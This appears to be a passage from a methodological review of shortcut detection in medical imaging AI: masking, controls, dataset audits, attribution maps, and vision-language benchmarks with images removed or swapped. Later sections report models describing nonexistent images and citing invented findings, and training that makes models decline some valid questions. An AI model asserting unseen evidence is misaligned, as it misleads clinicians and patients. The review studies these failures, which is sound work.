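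The pigmentation result was the most reproducible. After the classifiers were retrained with new random starts, the pigmentation slider raised the melanoma score in all 15 ISIC 2020 classifiers, by 3.12 logits on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 96%. It also raised the score in six classifiers trained on HAM10000. The regression slider had a clear effect in only one of those six.

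It is less certain what the 15 classifiers were responding to. Rahman and colleagues estimated how much of the pigmentation slider's effect came from each change it made. Overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation, the veil contributed less, and all the measured changes together explained only 10–29% of the variation in responses. The result is consistent with what dermatologists noticed in the images generated by DeGrave and colleagues, where the lesions were darker. But it doesn't isolate the effect of pigmentation. It also isn't evidence of a shortcut, because pigmentation is on the dermatologists' checklist.

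Side effects can also hide a response. The vessel slider had little overall effect on the ISIC classifiers. The analysis suggests that the classifiers did respond to vessels, but that the slider also weakened other features, which cancelled part of the effect.

### The same checks for a masking experiment

Masking needs no image generator, but researchers can check it with known answers too. For a positive control, they could add a small mark to the corner of 80% of the radiographs from sick patients and 20% of those from healthy ones, chosen at random within each group. Random selection keeps the mark from tending to appear with some other feature, as the vessels did with the veil. A network using only the mark would have an AUC of 0.80. If a network retrained on these radiographs with the lungs hidden scores lower than that, the training is too weak to find a clue of this strength, and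 a low score on the unmarked radiographs would not be reassuring.

Planting a mark in the corner of the images shows only whether the test works for clues of that kind. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted three clues in pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background and a tint over the whole image. They then made copies with everything except the clothes masked, added these to the training data, and tested the networks on pictures where the clue no longer predicted the label. Accuracy improved most clearly for the square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. The benefit for the tint was weaker and less consistent, because the tint also coloured the clothes, which were not masked.

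Retraining networks on masked images with shuffled labels gives a null distribution for the AUC. In the Chilean ear collection, near-duplicates in the training and test sets may have let networks recognise individual ears. Shuffling the labels image by image would hide this problem, because two photographs of the same ear would often get different labels. Researchers could instead give each ear one random label and use it for all its photographs. If networks trained on those labels had an AUC well above 0.5 on the test images, they would almost certainly be recognising ears. Splitting the data by patient should bring the AUC back to 0.5.

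Enlarging a mask until it covers the whole image provides another test that should give a null result, since an AUC above 0.5 on blank images would mean something has gone wrong. Sourget and colleagues note that the enlargement needed to cover a whole radiograph depends on the size of the original mask. A setting that blanks most images may therefore leave a strip visible at the edge of a few.

A fixed-model test instead needs a comparison with masks of equal area in random places. A single random box, as in the COVID-19 experiment by Haynes and colleagues, is an imperfect control. With many random boxes, a researcher can rank the drop from hiding the lungs against the drops from hiding other areas. Reaching the usual 5% significance level takes at least 19 random boxes, because if location makes no difference, hiding the lungs has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest of the 20 drops.

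### Counting models and patients

The 13% of significant null responses came from a test that treated each series of generated images as a separate piece of evidence. More images make the result for one classifier more precise, but they don't show how another classifier of the same design would behave. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the 95% interval for the effect of pigmentation on a single classifier extended about 0.72 logits either side of the estimate. The standard deviation between classifiers that differed only in their random start was 0.73. A single classifier could easily be 1.4 logits away from the average for its design, twice as far as its own interval extends.

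Images of the same patient are not separate evidence either. If a dataset has m images per patient, and the errors on two images of one patient have a correlation of r, then n images are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. The Chilean collection has 880 images of 180 patients, or 4.9 each. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 300 independent images, and an interval that ignored this would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7. For the same reason, a single reader, such as the resident who read Sourget and colleagues' masked radiographs, is one unit however many images that person reads.

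An interval for the effect of a mask can take both sources of variation into account:

1. Train several networks on full images and several on masked ones, each with a different random start, and keep each patient's images in one part of the data.
2. Draw a random sample of the test patients, allowing repeats, and include all of each patient's images.
3. Draw a random sample of the networks of each kind, again allowing repeats.
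4. Calculate the difference between the average AUCs for full and masked images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

With only five networks of each kind, this interval will still be somewhat too narrow, so publishing every network's AUC as well helps. Step 3 does not apply to a fixed-model test of one classifier, such as a product that a hospital has bought, and the patients are the units.

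### Looking for dependence without editing

Some features, such as a lesion's asymmetry or a patient's age, can't be masked. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, looked for the use of such features by comparing a classifier's scores for unedited images with the same diagnosis. If the melanoma score rises with age among patients who all have harmless moles, the diagnosis can't explain the trend.

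They tested whether a feature and the model's prediction are still related once the true diagnosis is known. One of their three tests subtracts each diagnosis's average from both the feature and the prediction, then measures the correlation between what is left. They counted this correlation as significant if it exceeded 99% of the correlations from 1,000 shuffles of the values. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relationships. The researchers counted a feature as used by the model if at least two of the three tests found a relationship.

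They applied this to 23 classifier outputs:

| Feature | Outputs that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Coloured patches | 22 |
| Patient's age | 20 |
| Shape of the border | 15 |
| Skin colour | 14 |
| Asymmetry | 9 |
| Number of colours in the lesion | 6 |
| Patient's sex | 4 |

As a negative control, Reimers and colleagues also tested four features that should be useless, including the angle of the lesion in the picture and the handwritten digit its outline most resembles. Only 2 of the 92 results were positive. Both were for the image's number in the ISIC archive, which may not be useless, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers.

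The 23 outputs do not come from independent classifiers. Eight belong to one ensemble, and the nine for melanoma come from only three network designs, with different ways of combining predictions for altered copies of an image.

A more serious problem is that a classifier can depend on a feature in this sense without using it. Skin changes with age, so a classifier that reads only the texture of a mole may give older patients higher scores. The test has a similar problem with coloured patches, because most of the images came from a study of children's moles, which may look different for other reasons. The dependence test compares different images, which Nauta and colleagues found overstated the effect of patches on their classifier. The test can suggest that age or asymmetry deserves attention, but editing an image can show whether a patch changes the prediction.

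### Auditing the records that come with a dataset

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that it was published in *npj Digital Medicine*. G-AUDIT starts from the recorded facts about each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph, and calculates two numbers for each attribute.

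Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis. It is 0 for an attribute that carries no information about the label and 1 for one that determines it. Detectability measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. Where the disease affects the image, the method trains separate networks on sick and healthy patients, so that they can't guess the attribute by recognising the disease. An attribute can become a shortcut only if it has both utility and detectability. For the ISIC 2019 images, labelled malignant or benign, the results were:

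| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original height and width remained detectable even after the researchers had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions. This is probably because the original dimensions correlate with the camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the image.

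In a dataset with equal numbers of melanomas and moles, a utility of 0.05 corresponds roughly to a ruler appearing beside 63% of the melanomas and 37% of the moles. Drenkow and colleagues tested the effect of such clues by planting a watermark that predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees. They trained classifiers on the marked images, then tested them on images where the watermark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. With a watermark as informative as the year or the image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower than on images where the watermark kept its original link to the diagnosis. This is close to a worst case, because a real clue is rarely so easy to see and would seldom reverse completely.

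*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably found nearly invisible planted artefacts in a check using hundreds of trained models. Masking would miss a faint artefact spread across the whole image, because some of it would remain in any unmasked part.

The audit can only examine attributes that someone recorded. ICT Health gives the example of two clinics with different cancer rates, only one of which regularly placed rulers in its photographs. If the records included the clinic but not the rulers, the audit could flag the clinic without revealing why. Masking doesn't need such records. Bissoto and colleagues used it to find that something in the skin around a lesion predicts melanoma, though they didn't identify what. Like tests that retrain a model, the audit examines the dataset rather than a particular classifier. A real sign of disease can also have high utility and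 detectability, so clinicians still have to judge which attributes are suspicious.

### Maps of what influenced a prediction

Attribution maps, such as the heatmaps that DeGrave and colleagues used to spot the letters on COVID-19 radiographs, need neither records nor a prior suspicion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether the maps would reveal them. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise children's stage of development from hand radiographs, after adding a hospital tag to every radiograph of a child who had not reached puberty.

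The researchers used edited images to establish whether each network relied on the tag. A network counted as relying on it if adding the tag to other radiographs changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty", and as normal if it changed fewer than 10%. They then compared the maps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical.

| Type of map | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
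|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network did not use it. Radiographs without the tag had nothing for the maps to highlight. All the maps worked poorly for another planted clue, a blurred background.

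Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to use various explanations to decide whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about a possible shortcut did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among those warned, only the group shown TCAV results rejected it. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and concludes that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

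Training a network to produce better-looking maps doesn't solve the problem. When Dembinsky and colleagues penalised networks for maps that highlighted areas outside the clothes, the share of the map on the clothes rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on masked copies raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, makes the maps easier to test by combining them over a whole dataset. It ranks image regions by their importance to three models: a disease model, a sex predictor and a model trained on balanced data. It removes whatever the first two rankings each share with the third, then measures the correlation between what remains. For chest radiographs labelled for fluid around the lungs, this correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 trained on data where sex almost determined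 the label. It fell towards zero as the researchers weakened the link between sex and label.

A positive control should behave this way, but the simpler test of whether sex can be read from a network's features did not. That test gave an AUC of 0.924 for the most biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one, although their reliance on sex should have differed greatly.

The researchers tested whether the highlighted regions matter by reducing their influence inside the network, then repeating this with shuffled versions of the same map. For photographs of faces, where the shortcut was the link between gender and hair colour, accuracy for the worst-classified group rose from 21% to 75% with the real map and stayed at 21% on average with shuffled ones. For chest radiographs, it rose only from 26% to 30% with one type of network and fell slightly with another. The signs of sex in a radiograph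 are probably too widespread for a map of regions to isolate, and masking a region would have the same problem.

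## Removing or swapping the image when testing models that read text and images

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns a written answer. Researchers often test general models of this kind, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, on medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A typical question has a short case history, a scan or photograph, and five possible diagnoses. The text alone may be enough to answer it, so researchers also run the models without the image, which is a fixed-model test with the whole image masked.

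### Accuracy with and without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models quiz questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would get 20% of these right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the image. It leaves out DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly in both cases.

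| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

Most of the models did almost as well on the JAMA questions without the images. GPT-4o's accuracy without the image was 3.4%, far below chance, because it often refused to answer.

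*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The paper states that accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them in every case, but its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, the model scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

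Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the averages for their medical and biological questions:

| Questions | Correct with image | Correct without image | Said the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs, yes/no and open | 67% | 31% | 36% |
| PathVQA (pathology), yes/no and open | 46% | 28% | 37% |
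| ReXVQA (chest radiographs), multiple choice | 74% | 61% | 13% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), multiple choice | 60% | 57% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, multiple choice | 43% | 41% | 3% |

The averages say little about GPT-5.5, which returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them.

On MedXpertQA-MM, images added one or two points for these models but 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. A small gain can therefore mean that a model reads the images poorly, even if the questions require them.

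### Where the answer can come from

The case history is the most obvious source of diagnostic clues outside the image. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used photographs from hospital skin consultations. GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 24.7% of cases from the photographs alone, and in 38.9% when it also had the referring clinician's notes. With notes, the figure was 46.6% when they already suggested a diagnosis and 32.2% when they did not. Some of that difference may come from easier cases, since a clinician is more likely to suggest a diagnosis when it is obvious. In an older pilot, *Evaluating the Diagnostic and Treatment Capabilities of GPT-4 Vision in Dermatology*, GPT-4 Vision was 89% accurate from the written case alone and 54% accurate from the image alone.

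The wording of a question can also help a model answer without the image, because people often ask about findings that are present. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* includes 452 questions about findings that radiologists had marked on the image. A language model that received only the text got 91.8% of them right, mostly by answering "yes", which was the correct answer to every question.

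A model can also get clues from the answer options. Gu and colleagues removed the images from the 175 questions and replaced the wrong options with diagnoses from unrelated questions. When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. If the wording of the questions had pointed to the answers, GPT-5 should still have found them among irrelevant options, so the original options must have helped. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which may make the right one stand out as the diagnosis most closely related to the others. GPT-5 may also have seen the same sets of options in its training data. With the images present, the replacements raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because unrelated diagnoses, such as a broken bone for an image of a rash, are easy to rule out.

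Many benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on their questions and answers. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. This suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmark, though perhaps only the style of its questions.

Models can do well without images even when they are unlikely to have seen the questions in training. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions that are not publicly available online, and the 2025 exam took place after the stated training cutoffs of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 77% of the 2025 questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 78%.

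### Guessing rates and text-only baselines

Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. For GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, this ratio is 43.9/65.5, or 67%. But random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so without images the model keeps 23.9/45.5, or 53%, of its advantage over guessing.

Random guessing is often too low a baseline. *NeuroQA* (2026) describes a benchmark of brain MRI questions on which guessing scores 39.5%, but always choosing the most common answer to each type of question scores 49.4% without using the scans. With the scans, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 46.3%, above the first baseline but below the second. Two clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of the questions, so the questions may be too hard, or their labels too unreliable, to show whether a model can read the scans.

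A model may also tend to give the same answer whatever the image shows. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no image, so it seemed to solve the normal cases and failed the abnormal ones. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on images with a finding and the accuracy on images without it, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models scored 21.9% without images, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

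The strictest baseline is a model trained on the benchmark's text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 ReXVQA questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the small model was trained on the benchmark's questions, its result doesn't show that the other models used the same clues. The radiologists also had not practised on thousands of questions from the same source.

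Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that at least one tested model answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. Lucky guesses probably account for many deletions. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from pure guessing.

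### When answering from the text is sound reasoning

Doctors also use the case history, and a good history can be enough to make the diagnosis without the image. In the study by Miki and colleagues, the five newly qualified radiologists scored between 65% and 83% on the 2025 exam with the images. The models' scores of 77% and 78% without the images may therefore reflect real medical knowledge.

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blank images. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 79.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 82.8% to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.2% to 55.3% for GPT-4o. One question described a 73-year-old man with a rough, brown growth that had clear margins, and several similar growths elsewhere. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed seborrhoeic keratosis without the image,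 which is a reasonable conclusion from that description.

GPT-4o's explanation was less reasonable because it cited small pits and cysts on the surface. These are visible in the missing image but are not among the details Felizzi and colleagues list from the text. The researchers present the case as inference without invented findings, but the model seems to have supported a sound diagnosis with evidence it didn't have.

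They also recommend models like GPT-4o for tasks that depend on images, because its accuracy fell the most without them. That doesn't follow, since they attribute the drop largely to refusals, and a model that refuses to answer without an image may still read images badly.

A model that scores highly without the image may still use the image when it has one. *PathoJev* (2026) reports two versions of a pathology model that scored almost the same on PathVQA with images, 94.6% and 95.1%. Without images, the smaller version fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%, so the larger version can get more from the text.

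### Swapping in an image that supports another answer

When the text and image agree, either may be enough for a model to reach its answer, so removing the image can't show which one it relies on. Swapping the image makes the two disagree. For example, a researcher could keep a history that suggests eczema but replace the photograph of eczema with one of psoriasis. If the model switches its answer to "psoriasis", it must have used the photograph. If it still answers "eczema", it is following the text or has failed to recognise psoriasis.

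Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with images that matched one of the wrong options. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. They see this as brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers.

The result is also evidence that the models used the images. The researchers' description implies that they counted the answer matching the new image as correct. If GPT-5 had ignored the images and repeated its original answers, at most 16.7% of them could have matched the new images. Its score of 51.7% means it switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

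Miki and colleagues instead swapped images at random between exam questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 of 94 questions correctly with the right images, 72 with no images and 65 with the wrong ones. GPT-5.1 answered 75, 73 and 69 correctly. A random image may not match any of the answer options, so this experiment can't test whether a model switches to the option that matches the new image. But it shows that Gemini 3 Pro's gain came from the images' content.

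The chest radiograph study used two kinds of image swap to distinguish a model's response to the disease from its response to any change of image. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about findings, then replaced each radiograph with another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one kind of swap and reversed in the other. The last two columns show how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

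| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

A model that read every radiograph correctly would have 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. The first three models used the images, but kept about half of their answers when the correct answer had reversed. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Without the same-answer swap, those changes could have looked like evidence that it was reading the radiographs.

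The text-only language model scored 55.3% on the same questions, higher than both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, although always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%.

Erasing a lesion changes only the finding in question, unlike swapping in another patient's image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) adds a matched control, a sham edit that leaves the lesion intact, to detect models that have simply become more likely to answer "absent".

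### Do models say that the image is missing?

Models that read text and images often don't point out that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images they had not attached, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models described the nonexistent images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a "mirage". Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

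The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a mole from a missing photograph, and melanoma was among the most common answers. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting to attach a picture. Responses in the companies' own chat interfaces more often mentioned that the image was missing, until the researchers added a similar statement to the prompts.

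The instructions in a benchmark can discourage a model from saying that the image is missing. For the multiple-choice tests, Asadi and colleagues told the models that they must select exactly one answer. When they also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Developers who use such guesses to find questions that don't need an image may therefore miss some. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages may occur because models form a false internal image or because they answer from biases in the text.

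The results also depend on what replaces the image. In the chest radiograph study, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer all 1,852 questions about findings when it received no image. When it received random noise, it declined 840 and answered "no" to the others. With a photograph of a cat, it declined 1,599, usually explaining that there was no chest. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer to 64% of the questions it had answered correctly with the image.

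Masking only the relevant part of an image may be harder for a model to detect than removing the whole image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masked the main lesion in 200 skin images. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training causes the problem, because it never includes missing or mismatched images and so never rewards a model for declining. They trained ten open models on extra copies of each question with a blank image, an unrelated image, or a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's chest radiograph, and taught them to decline these copies. The rate of mirages on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind. The training also made models decline some questions that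 had the right image, between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs of one model.
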